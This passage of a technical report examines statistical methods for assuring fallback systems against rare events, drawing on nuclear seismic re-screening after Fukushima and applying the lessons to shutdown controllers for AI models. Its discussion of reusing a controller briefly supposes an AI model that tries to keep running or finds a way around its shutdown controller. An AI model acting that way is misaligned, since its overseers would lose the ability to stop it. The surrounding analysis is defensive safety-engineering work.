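In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the forecast on real prompts that a dataset had marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a model's reply began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, and about 60 times too low in one example chosen to illustrate a large error. This can happen when a dangerous kind of prompt is common enough to appear in deployment but too rare to appear in the test. If scores on common prompts contain little information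 about the rare ones, a better formula won't help.

They therefore propose changing the model. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set, and train the model so that its results on the first predict its results on the second. In a game where a model must not reveal a password, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and lowered the worst-case risk about as much as training for safety directly. The method makes predictability a design goal, as simplicity is for a fallback controller. But the training prompts have to include rare hazardous ones, so the method cannot prepare a model for a hazard of which nobody has collected examples.

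### Bounding every distribution that fits the known facts

*Distributionally robust* methods consider a whole family of distributions and guarantee safety under the worst of them. Suppose engineers know only the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of a load. For every distribution with those values, Cantelli's inequality gives

$$P(X \ge \mu + k s) \le \frac{1}{1 + k^2}.$$

For the right-hand side to be one in 10,000, $k$ has to be about 100. For a normal distribution, 3.7 is enough. If the daily peak wind at a site averages 10 m/s with a standard deviation of 3 m/s, a mast would have to withstand 21 m/s if the peaks are normally distributed and 310 m/s, close to the speed of sound, in the worst case. If the distribution is known to have a single peak, $k$ falls only to about 67.

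Cantelli's limit is this high because one distribution reaches it. Under that distribution, the load is almost always slightly below average, and about one time in 10,000 it is 100 standard deviations above it. An engineer who took 1,000 measurements would have a 90 per cent chance of seeing only the ordinary value, and would then estimate a standard deviation of zero. So engineers can rely on even this cautious bound only if they know the true standard deviation, including the part that comes from events they have never seen.

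A more practical version starts from a model of the disturbances and considers every distribution within a distance $\beta$ of it. Cherenson, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties*, use it to decide when a backup controller should take over. Let $H$ be the safety margin in a simulated run, with a negative value meaning failure, and let $L$ be the most that the margin can change for each unit of change in the disturbance. Then

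$$\max_{Q \text{ within } \beta} P_Q(H < 0) \;\le\; P_{\text{model}}(H \le L\beta).$$

If every real disturbance is within $\beta$ of a modelled one, the real margin is within $L\beta$ of the simulated margin. Engineers can therefore simulate only the modelled disturbances and count any run with a margin smaller than $L\beta$ as a failure. For a simulated racing car, Cherenson and colleagues set $L$ to 2 and $\beta$ to 0.25, so a run that came within half a metre of the track's edge counted as a failure.

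A simple vehicle using the method avoided obstacles in 96 per cent of 25 simulated runs. Four other methods did so in 4 to 28 per cent of runs, although for two of them, runs in which the software found no solution were counted as unsafe. For an F-16 flying low through a canyon, the method raised the share of safe runs from 40 to 88 per cent. The main controllers were conventional, but a learned one could replace them because the method treats them as a black box. Cherenson and colleagues designed the F-16's backup by hand and did not formally verify it, so their theorem does not strictly cover that result.

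The theorem assumes that $\beta$ is known, but in practice the paper suggests adjusting it to trade performance against robustness. The distance allows each disturbance to shift by at most $\beta$, so for extreme events the family again amounts to a bounded set of disturbances. It excludes any distribution that gives even a one-in-a-billion probability to a gust more than $\beta$ stronger than any in the model.

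Other distances limit only the average shift, so a few events can still move a long way. *Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control* (2026) shows how independent samples can limit the distance between the observed and true distributions, so engineers don't have to guess it. For rare events, this takes a lot of data. If the average shift is at most $\beta$, then at most a fraction $\beta/t$ of events can have moved further than $t$. To limit that fraction to one in 10,000 when $t$ is one standard deviation, $\beta$ has to be a ten-thousandth of a standard deviation. Even for a single quantity, the distance typically shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so engineers would need something like 100 million samples.

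### Comparing the next case with earlier ones

Conformal methods, such as the one that calibrated the vision monitor for taxiing aircraft, work for a distribution of any shape. Engineers give each of $n$ past cases a score for how extreme it was, and set a limit at the highest. They assume that the next case is *exchangeable* with the earlier ones, meaning that the $n+1$ cases were equally likely to arrive in any order. Each case then has the same chance of being the most extreme, so

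$$P(\text{next score} > \text{highest of } n) \le \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

A claim of one in 10,000 therefore requires 9,999 cases. That rate is an average over all the records engineers might have collected. With any single record of 9,999 cases, there can be a 37 per cent chance that the true rate is above one in 10,000. For 95 per cent confidence, engineers need about 30,000 cases, as many as failure-free testing requires.

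The guarantee also depends on the kind of case used for calibration. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes a robot that hands over to a fallback controller when it is likely to spill a bottle. To limit missed spills, the researchers calibrated the alarm on actions that had caused spills. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) instead calibrates on successful runs, which are much easier to collect, but the resulting guarantee limits false alarms rather than missed failures. Nobody has 10,000 real examples of an extreme event, and simulated examples are exchangeable with real ones only if the simulator produces them in the right proportions.

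A fallback also changes the distribution, because switching controllers affects which situations the machine encounters next. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) handles this by calibrating twice, first to decide when to switch and then on complete runs with switching enabled.

Small departures from exchangeability can greatly change small probabilities. If one future case in 1,000 is of a new kind that always exceeds the limit, a risk of one in 10,000 becomes about eleven in 10,000. Exchangeability fails altogether when an opponent probes the monitor and uses the result of each attempt to choose the next.

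### Simulating rare events on purpose

To estimate a probability of one in 10,000 to within about 10 per cent, ordinary simulation needs a million runs. *Importance sampling* saves effort by generating dangerous cases far more often than they occur and then correcting for it. If $p(x)$ is the probability of case $x$ in normal operation and $q(x)$ its probability in the simulation, then

$$P(\text{failure}) = \text{average over } q \text{ of } \left[\mathbf{1}(x \text{ fails}) \times \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right],$$

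where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If a sensor fault occurs on one real trip in 10,000 and on half the simulated ones, each failure with that fault counts as 1/5,000 of a failure.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use such estimates to calculate upper limits with a stated confidence. With a million simulated flights of a small drone, they showed that it broke its height limits at most 1.38 per cent of the time. Ordinary sampling gave a limit of 1.43 per cent, and the true figure was about 1.37. The advantage can disappear for very small probabilities. Their formula requires at least 86,000 runs to establish a limit of one in 10,000 at 95 per cent confidence, whereas 30,000 ordinary runs without a failure would be enough. DNV, a certification company that worked on the method, explains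 in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* that any such guarantee also depends on the simulator and on the assumed distribution of operating conditions.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, show how much that second assumption can matter. They estimated how often a random prompt makes a language model produce an extremely long answer, which is expensive for whoever runs it. Their method reaches the rare event in stages:

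1. They send the model 1,000 random prompts and keep the 100 with the longest answers.
2. They alter those prompts slightly to make 900 new ones, and reject any whose answers are shorter than the cutoff from the first step.
3. They again keep the top tenth, raise the cutoff and repeat until at least a tenth of the answers reach the target length.

Each stage that keeps a tenth contributes a factor of 0.1, so with $m$ stages

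$$\hat{P} = 0.1^{\,m-1} \times \text{share of the last set that reaches the target}.$$

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, the cutoffs rose from 878 tokens (short pieces of text) to 1,719 and then 8,118. About a third of the last set reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability is $0.1^3 \times 0.335$, or about one prompt in 3,000. This estimate took 3,700 runs, and ordinary sampling would have produced about one answer of that length in the same number. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the estimate was one in 76.

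The researchers generated random 40-token prompts with the help of a second language model. Some estimates changed greatly when they changed that second model. One Nvidia model gave an over-long answer to 54.5 per cent of prompts from one source and 0.93 per cent from another. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn against reading the figures as rates in actual use. They also do not claim that their estimates are accurate for events much rarer than those they could check by ordinary sampling.

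The distribution is known in one situation. A language model picks each token at random from probabilities that it calculates itself, so developers can compute the probability of any output for a given prompt and surroundings. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses these probabilities to estimate how often rare events occur, by adjusting a copy of the model to misbehave more often and then correcting for the change. The paper tests this method on more than 300 kinds of event, some as rare as one in a billion, but only on models that are small by current standards. Such an estimate can be reliable for the model's own randomness, but developers still need to know which prompts people will send.

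Engineers can also turn the assumed distribution into a requirement. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the software of a commercial self-driving truck in a simulated scene where another vehicle cuts in front. They added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. In 2,000 ordinary runs the truck never crashed. One search method learned to choose errors that made it crash in 94.6 per cent of 300 runs. Another, which stayed closer to plausible errors, caused nine crashes in 300 runs. Four of these were physically unavoidable, and five were failures of the planning software.

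The searches chose errors in order to cause crashes, so these percentages are not crash rates. Instead of measuring a real sensor, Warner and colleagues treat their error model as an upper limit that any sensor must meet. They argue that a truck whose sensor meets this limit should be at least as safe as the simulated one, and engineers can test whether a sensor does. But the model multiplies the probabilities of the errors at each moment, so it treats several seconds of error in the same direction as extremely unlikely, even though a misaligned sensor would produce such errors.

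### Measuring how wrong the estimate can be

*Info-gap theory*, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, starts from a best estimate and asks how far reality can depart from it before a design fails. If $U(h)$ is the set of events within a departure $h$ of the estimate, the *robustness radius* of design $d$ is

$$\hat{h}(d) = \max\{h \ge 0 : d \text{ survives every event in } U(h)\}.$$

Suppose a shutdown controller runs on a 12 kWh battery during power cuts, and its designers' best estimate is that it will need 1 kW for four hours. If the actual power and duration both exceed this estimate by the same proportion $h$, the battery is sufficient if $4(1+h)^2 \le 12$. This gives a radius of 0.73, which means the power and duration can both be up to 73 per cent above the estimate.

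The radius is not a probability, so a value of 0.73 is reassuring if power cuts rarely last much longer than expected but alarming if one may well last four times as long.

### The methods compared

| Method | What it guarantees | What it assumes | What a claim of one in 10,000 takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded set | No failure for any event in the set | Events stay inside the set | A separate argument that at most one demand in 10,000 falls outside |
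| Extreme-value theory | An estimate of how severe rare events get | One unchanging process, with a tail that keeps its shape | Thousands of threshold crossings to pin down the shape |
| Distributionally robust bound | A limit on failure for every distribution in a family | The true distribution belongs to the family | A margin of 100 standard deviations, if only the mean and variance are known |
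| Conformal method | A limit on the chance that the next case is more extreme than earlier ones | Future cases are exchangeable with past ones | 9,999 cases, or about 30,000 for 95% confidence |
| Rare-event simulation | An estimated probability with a known sampling error | The simulator and the model of normal operation are right | A few thousand targeted runs for an estimate, and many more for a firm limit |
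| Info-gap theory | The largest departure from the estimate that the design survives | A sensible estimate and a sensible way to measure departures | It gives no probability |

### Does the choice of set hide a probability?

Critics of bounded sets and info-gap theory object that both rely on an unstated judgement about probability. Engineers design for gusts of 40 m/s and not 80 because they think 80 is very unlikely. If they then claim a failure rate below one in 10,000, they must believe that gusts above 40 m/s are rarer than that.

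Info-gap theory has the same problem, as the battery example shows. If the battery's designers trust their figure for power more than the one for duration, they might let the power depart from its estimate by only half as much. The same battery's radius then rises from 0.73 to 1. To choose between the two versions, the designers must decide which errors are more likely. The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has also criticised the theory for searching outwards from an estimate that may be badly wrong, in which case the radius describes events around the wrong point.

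Defenders can reply that defining a bounded set takes much less knowledge than specifying a full distribution. Engineers only have to judge whether the total probability outside the set is small enough, not how likely each event inside it is. Some sets also follow from physical limits. For example, an AI whose only connection to the outside is a one-gigabit-per-second cable cannot send data faster than that, however it behaves.

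The methods can also compare designs without any probabilities. If one design survives every event that another survives, it is at least as safe under every distribution. A 15 kWh battery meets this condition when compared with a 12 kWh one. A design with a larger radius does not necessarily meet it. A 5 kW generator with six hours of fuel has a radius of 0.5, yet it would survive a five-hour power cut at 3 kW that drains the 12 kWh battery.

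The reply is sound for comparisons and for limits that physics or equipment enforces, but it does not justify a claim about how often a system will fail. Assessors who make such a claim from a bounded set should say how likely they think events outside the set are, and why, so that others can challenge the estimate.

The objection is weaker when the hazard is an attacker, because there may be no stable probability to state. The set then describes what the attacker can do, such as their computing power or the number of attempts they can make. Designers can enforce some of these limits themselves, for example by capping requests per account, but they then have to show that an attacker cannot get around the cap by opening more accounts.

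## How can earlier evaluations be credited and the gaps tested?

When engineers learn that a hazard may be worse than they assumed, an earlier proof or test still holds for the events it covered, and they need new evidence only for the other events. *Crediting* an earlier evaluation means accepting it as evidence for a new claim. A *gap test* examines conditions that the credited evidence does not cover.

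US nuclear plants provide the fullest example. In March 2012, a year after an earthquake and tsunami caused the Fukushima accident, the NRC told plant owners to recalculate their earthquake hazard with current methods. The industry had too few specialists to analyse every plant in depth at once, so it agreed with the NRC on a series of checks to identify the plants that could rely on their original design or on examinations from the 1990s. Only the rest would need a full new risk assessment.

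### What the 1990s examinations could not show

In 1991 the NRC asked the owners of every plant to look for weaknesses to earthquakes, fires, high winds, floods and other external events. EPRI reviewed the earthquake results for 110 reactor units. The owners of 41 units had done a full risk assessment, which combines the hazard curve with the fragility of individual components and a model of how their failures could damage the core. The owners of another 65 had done a simpler *margin assessment*, which estimates the strongest shaking that the plant can survive with high confidence. Almost all owners reported no "vulnerabilities", though they used the word in different ways. Owners still proposed improvements at 70 per cent of the plants.

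In the 2000s, companies hoping to build new reactors updated the earthquake models for the central and eastern United States, and some hazard estimates rose. NRC staff combined the new estimates with the plant capacities from the 1990s. By September 2010 they had found that the estimated frequency of core damage from earthquakes had changed at some plants by between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 a year. They saw no immediate danger, but the change was large enough to justify further work.

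The calculation estimated the risk but didn't show which structures and components were responsible for it, which the NRC needed to know before it could decide what to require. Suppose, as a simplified example, that an examination reports a 1 per cent chance of core damage at 0.3 g. The weak point might be a water tank, which is sensitive to slow swaying, or a cabinet of relays, which is sensitive to rapid vibration. Staff can combine the plant's overall fragility with a new hazard curve to get a new total, but the owner can't tell from that total whether to strengthen the tank or the cabinet.

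### How the screening worked

EPRI wrote the guidance, and the NRC endorsed it in February 2013. Each plant went through these steps:

1. The owner recalculated the hazard curve and derived a new site design spectrum from it.
2. The owner compared this spectrum with the original safe shutdown earthquake between 1 and 10 Hz (vibrations per second). If the original design was at least as strong throughout that range, the plant needed no new risk assessment.
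3. If the original design fell short, the owner could compare the new spectrum with the plant's high-confidence capacity from the 1990s examination, as long as the examination was good enough.
4. If the plant passed either comparison but the new spectrum was higher above 10 Hz, the owner had to check components that rapid vibration might upset.
5. The remaining plants were candidates for a full risk assessment.

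Suppose a plant's original design covers 0.40 g at 5 Hz and the new spectrum reaches 0.50 g. The plant fails the second step. It passes the third if the 1990s examination showed a capacity of 0.60 g at 5 Hz and enough capacity at the other frequencies.

The NRC's *Screening and Prioritization Results* (2014) explains that shaking at 1 to 10 Hz has the greatest potential effect on important equipment and structures, and that faster vibration generally has little effect on large components. The design earthquake is a curve of shaking strength across frequencies, so a plant could be strong enough at one frequency and too weak at another.

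EPRI allowed small exceptions. The new spectrum could exceed the old one by up to 10 per cent at a single frequency if, on average across the neighbouring frequencies, it was no higher than the old one. At sites with weak shaking, a plant that fell short only below 2.5 Hz had to check only the items that slow movement can damage, such as tanks whose water might slosh and soil that might liquefy.

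EPRI also wanted to use a published regional model of earthquake sources without updating it for each plant, arguing that this was good enough for a screening study. The NRC's *Endorsement of Electric Power Research Institute Final Draft Report 1025287* (2013) accepted the model for a different reason, which was that it was up to date and detailed enough to produce an estimate for each site. Staff wanted site-specific estimates because these would determine which plants had to do a full assessment. This standard was sensible because a plant that wrongly passes the screening may never get the further analysis that might reveal the error.

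### When an old examination counts

Owners could not use 1990s examinations of reduced scope at all. They could use those of "focused" scope only after adding a full review of soil failures and relay chatter. EPRI then required every owner to confirm four points:

- The company had kept the commitments it made in the examination.
- Every modification that the examination relied on was in place.
- The company could justify any weakness that the NRC had found when it reviewed the examination.
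- Later changes to the plant had not undermined the conclusions.

If an owner could not confirm all four, the examination might be unusable even if its analysis was excellent. Owners also had to describe how they handled nine technical matters, including structural models, the choice of equipment to examine, inspections on foot, fragility estimates and independent review.

The capacity had to be the one the examination had demonstrated, even if the target had been higher. For a margin assessment, EPRI used the lowest capacity of any component. This is cautious because a plant may survive the failure of its weakest component if another can do the same job.

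The NRC was more flexible about the technical criteria. Its staff would judge an owner's answers as a whole and could accept an examination that fell short on one or more criteria. This is reasonable when one part of an evaluation can make up for another, such as when careful inspections compensate for a crude structural model. It is riskier when the parts deal with different failures, because a good structural model won't reveal a faulty relay that nobody checked. An assessor who accepts a weak part should state which other evidence makes up for it.

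None of the examinations, however good, had covered the pools that hold spent nuclear fuel, so plants that passed based on their 1990s results still had to evaluate their pools separately.

### Testing components under rapid shaking

Rapid shaking was another known gap. The original design earthquakes had little energy above 10 Hz, whereas some of the new estimates peaked between 25 and 30 Hz. The 1990s examinations had covered rapid shaking only indirectly, through a list of relay models already known to be sensitive to shocks. Owners could replace these "bad actors", analyse the circuits or rely on operators to correct the effects.

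EPRI first narrowed down what to test. In a steady vibration with peak acceleration $a$ and frequency $f$, an object moves from its central position by at most

$$x = \frac{a}{(2\pi f)^2}.$$

At 1 g, the peak displacement is about 1 cm at 5 Hz but only 0.3 mm at 30 Hz. Equipment bends much less in rapid shaking, so a part that breaks under stress is more likely to break in the ordinary slow tests. The remaining concern in rapid shaking was devices that can fail without breaking, such as relays and switches whose contacts may chatter and controls whose settings may drift. EPRI left out valves because manufacturers had already tested them at up to 100 Hz for other purposes.

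The first phase of testing used 11 components to choose a test method. EPRI tried shaking at a single frequency that swept from 16 to 64 Hz, random shaking in three directions at once, and random shaking with an added narrow band of frequencies to imitate a vibrating cabinet. Each time, engineers increased the shaking until a contact chattered, usually for at least 2 milliseconds, or the shake table reached its limit. The single-frequency test exaggerated the components' sensitivity. The narrow-band test was probably the most realistic, but it took a long time. EPRI therefore chose random shaking between 20 and 40 Hz for the second phase.

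*High Frequency Seismic Testing of Potentially Sensitivity Components* (Richards, Merz and Hardy, 2015) reports tests of 153 components, carried out in nine weeks spread over ten months. A large majority reached the limits of the shake table without a malfunction. For every device that chattered below 10 g, the researchers compared the result with earlier tests of that device at 4.5 to 16 Hz. In every case, the slower shaking had caused chatter at the same or a lower acceleration. They concluded that some components are sensitive to vibration, but none is especially sensitive to rapid vibration.

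This result showed that the old slow tests had been at least as demanding as rapid shaking for these sensitive devices, so owners could credit those tests for rapid shaking too. The researchers chose the 153 components by judgement, to cover common types and makers, so the results are only a guide to how many models have a special sensitivity. If the components had been a random sample, they would support 95 per cent confidence that the share is below about 2 per cent.

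The comparison with slow tests also covered only devices that chattered below 10 g. In the first phase, two relay models that had withstood 12.5 g in slow shaking behaved abnormally above 30 Hz, so the comparison may not apply to devices this rugged. The mechanical argument adds support beyond the sample, but it is stronger for parts that break than for contacts that chatter.

### From 60 sites to 15

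In May 2014 the NRC (2014) sorted the 60 nuclear plant sites east of the Rocky Mountains by whether they needed a full seismic risk assessment. It gave priority to 21, because their new hazard estimates were well above what they were designed for or the estimated shaking was strong in absolute terms. It had not yet decided about another 23, and the remaining 16 did not need a full assessment. If the staff could not settle a plant's status in time, for instance because their hazard estimate differed from the owner's, they provisionally treated the plant as having failed the screening.

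The announcement attributed all 16 passes to the plants' original designs. The more precise NRC letter that accompanied it says that the new hazard exceeded the Susquehanna plant's original design, and that the plant passed because of its capacity in the 1990s examination.

| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| May 2014 | Of 60 central and eastern sites, 21 have priority for a full assessment, 23 are undecided and 16 pass |
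| By May 2015 | 33 sites nationwide, now including the west, are due to do a full assessment |
| October 2015 | The NRC reduces the 33 to 20 |
| January 2021 | 15 sites have completed a full assessment, and the NRC has reviewed them all |

The NRC's *Final Determination of Licensee Seismic Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2015) explains why the number of sites that needed these assessments fell from 33 to 20. Staff first looked at how far the new hazard exceeded the original design and how strong the shaking was. If neither was significant, they made a general estimate of how often earthquakes would damage the core and considered how well that type of containment building would hold. Thirteen sites passed both checks, including four of the 21 that had received priority a year earlier.

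A rough total was enough for this decision. Staff can judge whether a plant's risk is low without knowing which component contributes most. They need that information only when the total is too high and someone has to decide what to strengthen.

According to the NRC's *Post Fukushima Flooding and Seismic Hazard Reevaluation Status* (2021), owners at 49 sites had also submitted limited evaluations by January 2021, on subjects such as fuel pools and rapid vibration. Five sites were missing from the list of full assessments, including Indian Point and Palisades, where the NRC had postponed the remaining work until after their planned closing dates.

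The NRC's *Staff Review of Seismic Probabilistic Risk Assessment* for the Robinson plant in South Carolina concluded that no further regulatory action was necessary, based on commitments the owner had made. Munson and colleagues later used additional geological data to refine the hazard estimates for many sites, and found no reason to change any screening decision. Their work is a useful check on the hazard side of the comparison, but it does not test the capacities from the 1990s.

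### Strengthening the plants in the meantime

The programme took almost nine years, and the NRC needed a reason to let the plants keep running in the meantime. Its first reason was a March 2014 EPRI study of all the affected plants, which found no overall increase in earthquake risk. NRC staff confirmed that this agreed with their own 2010 results. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because EPRI followed the staff's method, which relied on 1990s estimates of the shaking each plant could withstand. If those estimates were too high, both studies would have underestimated the risk.

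The second reason depended on new reviews as well as old capacities. Plants whose new hazard exceeded their original design had to do an "expedited" review of one way to cool the core after losing all alternating-current power and their normal means of removing heat. The NRC wanted the equipment needed for this to survive shaking of up to twice the safe shutdown earthquake. For the priority plants, the reviews were due by December 2014 and any reinforcement by December 2016, before most of the full risk assessments.

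Owners at 34 sites completed these reviews, and some found problems. The *Expedited Seismic Evaluation Process (ESEP) Report* for the Monticello plant in Minnesota concluded that further evaluation, modification or other action was needed to ensure enough margin. Strengthening one route to a safe state first is a good way to reduce risk while a longer analysis continues. Engineers could do the same for an AI service by making sure one simple way to cut its power works before analysing every other way to stop it.

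### Certifying for a short time first

The nuclear scheme extends credit from one level of severity to another. Engineers can also extend credit from a short period of use to a longer one by *bootstrapping*. They certify a system for limited use and, if nothing goes wrong, count that experience as evidence for the next period.

Bloomfield and Rushby apply this to aviation's target of a billion hours, which covers the whole life of an aircraft type. Only a few aircraft fly in the first year, so assurance for 100,000 hours may be enough. Under conservative Bayesian inference, 10,000 hours of failure-free testing can support this if assessors have strong prior confidence that the system has no faults. The experience from a successful first year can then support assurance for a longer period and a larger fleet.

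If each period is ten times as long as the failure-free record before it, the record grows elevenfold each time. After $k$ periods it reaches

$$10{,}000 \times 11^k \text{ hours},$$

which passes a billion when $k$ is 5. At 3,000 flying hours a year, the first 100,000 hours would take 33 aircraft one year, and the next period would take 367 aircraft one year. The certificate therefore limits how quickly the fleet can grow.

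The next table applies the earlier formula for conservative Bayesian inference, assuming that before testing, the assessors were 95 per cent confident that the system had no faults.

| Failure-free hours so far | Next period | Highest chance of a failure in that period | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100,000 hours | 3.6% | 4 in 10 million |
| 110,000 | 1.1 million hours | 3.6% | 3 in 100 million |
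| 1.21 million | 12.1 million hours | 3.6% | 3 in a billion |

The limit is the same for each period because it depends only on how the new period compares with the record so far. The limits should not be added, since each assumes a different worst-case failure rate. At the outset, the chance that the system ever fails is at most 5 per cent, which is the assessors' initial doubt.

This method assumes that the future will resemble the past. Bloomfield and Rushby list ways in which it may not, including changes in the surroundings, software updates and effects that build up over time. The method also works best when the system is in constant use. A flight controller provides evidence every hour it runs, but a shutdown system does so only when something triggers it. Suppose a shutdown system faces ten demands a year and one in 1,000 is extreme. There is a 90 per cent chance that it will face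 no extreme demands in its first ten years, so a perfect record may cover only ordinary ones. For such a system, assessors should count demands of each kind instead of hours, and test the extreme ones deliberately.

A period may also end in a failure. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that aviation authorities investigate every incident and can order repairs or ground a fleet, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. They cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if the aircraft keep flying after a fault is found and some repairs are imperfect. This approach assumes the first failure is survivable. Aviation rules make that more likely by requiring that no single fault can cause a catastrophe, but a shutdown system's first failure may come when the system is needed most.

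### Do early users bear too much risk?

Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, has criticised bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulated experience. With no other evidence, 10,000 failure-free hours leave a 91 per cent chance of at least one failure in the next 100,000 hours. The first users, and any bystanders whom a failure could harm, would in effect be carrying out the missing tests.

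According to Bloomfield and Rushby, Koopman accepts the method when it starts from justified prior confidence. They agree with Koopman that even then it exposes early users to greater risk. In the table, the limit on the average chance of failure per hour is 11 times as high in the first period as in the second. The system need not have improved between the two periods, since the second group of users benefits from what the first group's experience has shown.

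Bloomfield and Rushby reply that this is ethically acceptable because assessors first show that the initial risk is tolerable. Assessors then use successful operation to reduce their estimate further. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this approach with the British principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable".

The reply is convincing if the assessors set the tolerable risk before the first period and apply it to that period alone. A low average risk over the system's whole life would not justify a high early risk. Whether the first period meets the standard depends mainly on prior confidence. With 95 per cent confidence, the limit of 3.6 per cent would be far too high for a failure that could kill hundreds of people. With 99.9 per cent confidence, the limit falls to 0.07 per cent. Bootstrapping can spread the testing over many years, but assessors still need an initial case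 that the system is free of faults.

### Reusing a fallback with a new AI model

The nuclear scheme suggests four conditions for giving an old evaluation credit. The design must be the same, the new conditions must be no harsher than those the design has withstood, the evaluation's quality must be known, and someone must have identified what the evaluation left out. Suppose a company has a shutdown controller that cuts an AI model off from its servers. Engineers tested the controller with a model that ran on up to 2,000 machines and took up to 50 actions a second, and the company now wants to use it with a newer model.

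To meet the first condition, the company has to show that the controller's software, settings, hardware and connections are unchanged. EPRI's check on later plant modifications is a good precedent, because a small change elsewhere can disable a safety system that nobody has touched. For example, engineers may have given the new model a second network connection that the controller does not cut.

The second condition is harder to meet because AI has no agreed scale of severity. The company can still compare the new model's operation with the old tests one measurement at a time, much as the nuclear engineers compared ground motion at each frequency. If the new model uses 1,500 machines but takes 200 actions a second, the old tests cover the number of machines but not the speed. The company could test the controller at the higher speed, or limit the new model to 50 actions a second and use the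 old result.

Small allowances can add up over several releases. If each new model is allowed to exceed the last by 2 per cent, the tenth could exceed the one engineers tested by up to 22 per cent. Engineers should therefore compare each new model with the results of the original tests.

For the third condition, the company needs records of how the engineers tested the controller and what it withstood, which may be less than their target. The fourth condition requires a list of untested situations, which might include a network fault during the shutdown or a model that tries to keep running. A more capable model may also find a way around the controller that its predecessor could not, even if every measured quantity is lower.

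A simple formula shows how much gap testing the company needs. If a share $g$ of demands falls in the gap, then

$$P(\text{failure}) = (1-g)\, f_{\text{old}} + g\, f_{\text{gap}},$$

where $f_{\text{old}}$ is the failure probability on demands that the old evidence covers and $f_{\text{gap}}$ is the probability on the rest. Suppose the old evidence supports a limit of one in 1,000 and 5 per cent of demands fall in the gap. Without a gap test, the controller might fail on all of those, so the overall limit is about 5 per cent. If it passes 300 random tests from the gap, the company can claim with 95 per cent confidence that $f_{\text{gap}}$ is at most 1 per cent, and the overall limit falls to about one in 690. (If the old limit also has 95 per cent confidence, the company can be at least 90 per cent confident in the combined one.)

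But $g$ is often unknown for extreme events. The company can then claim only the larger of the two limits, in this case 1 per cent. To claim one in 1,000 whatever the value of $g$, it would need about 3,000 tests in the gap, as many as the original claim needed. EPRI avoided this because it shook each device until the device malfunctioned or the table reached its limit, and because it had a physical reason to expect slow shaking to be worse. Nobody has found a comparable law relating an AI model's behaviour in familiar situations to its behaviour in new ones.

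### Credit between models in the EU code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act, is voluntary and allows a similar kind of credit. A developer may skip some requirements, such as an evaluation by outside experts, if a model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular serious risk when compared with a suitable reference model. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the harm to arise. On quick tests of relevant capabilities, the new model must not score higher than the reference by more than a negligible amount. It must also have no known differences in design, behaviour or safeguards that are likely to increase the risk.

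These conditions resemble the nuclear ones. The capability tests compare hazards, as the spectra did, assuming that a less capable model can do less harm. The check for known differences matches the requirement for an unchanged design. The developer must also know the reference model well, which helps establish the quality of the earlier evidence.

The code is more lenient than the NRC about old evaluations. A reference model must normally have completed the full risk assessment, but a model that was on the market before the code appeared can also qualify if there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The NRC required owners to show that the 1990s examinations were sound and to check the fuel pools those examinations had left out. If the evaluation of a reference model missed a hazard, the evaluation of every model that relies on the comparison may miss it too.

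The provision also concerns the risk from a model, not the reliability of its shutdown system. A developer could use a favourable comparison as evidence that the new model will place no harsher demands on an existing shutdown system, but would still have to test the system on anything the earlier evaluation missed.

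## Why do fallback systems fail in the events they were built for?

Earlier tests of a backup count for little if the next emergency disables the backup along with the system it protects. Engineers often make a first estimate of this risk with the *beta-factor model*. It takes two similar backups that each fail with probability $p$ on a demand and divides their failures into two groups. A share $\beta$ comes from causes that disable both backups at once, and the rest strike each backup independently. Then

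$$P(\text{both fail}) = \beta p + \left[(1-\beta)\,p\right]^2.$$

If each backup fails once in 100 demands and 5 per cent of failures are shared, the first term is 5 in 10,000 and the second is 0.9 in 10,000. The backups therefore fail together about 6 times in 10,000 demands, whereas independent ones would do so once. A third identical backup lowers the figure only to 5 in 10,000, because in this model a shared cause disables that one too. Reducing $\beta$ to 1 per cent lowers it to 2 in 10,000, so here it is better to separate two backups than to add a third. (The constant $C$ in the two-channel limit makes a similar allowance for shared causes.)

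Engineers choose $\beta$ from failure records, or from checklists that ask how different the backups are and how far apart they are placed. Most of the records come from ordinary demands, but the shared portion of failures can be much larger in an extreme event. Suppose the figures above hold for ordinary demands, but one demand in 100 comes from a flood, and floods disable both backups half the time. The pair then fails together about 56 times in 10,000. If only one demand in 10,000 comes from a flood, the number stays close to 6. An assessor therefore cannot determine $\beta$ without knowing how common floods are.

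### Flooded generators at Fukushima

A nuclear reactor still produces heat after it shuts down, so it needs electricity to run its cooling pumps. Slides from Tokai University (2025) list six outside power lines and 12 emergency diesel generators at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut all six lines, and the tsunami that followed stopped 11 of the generators. If each generator failed independently on one demand in 100, 11 particular generators would fail together once in $10^{22}$ demands.

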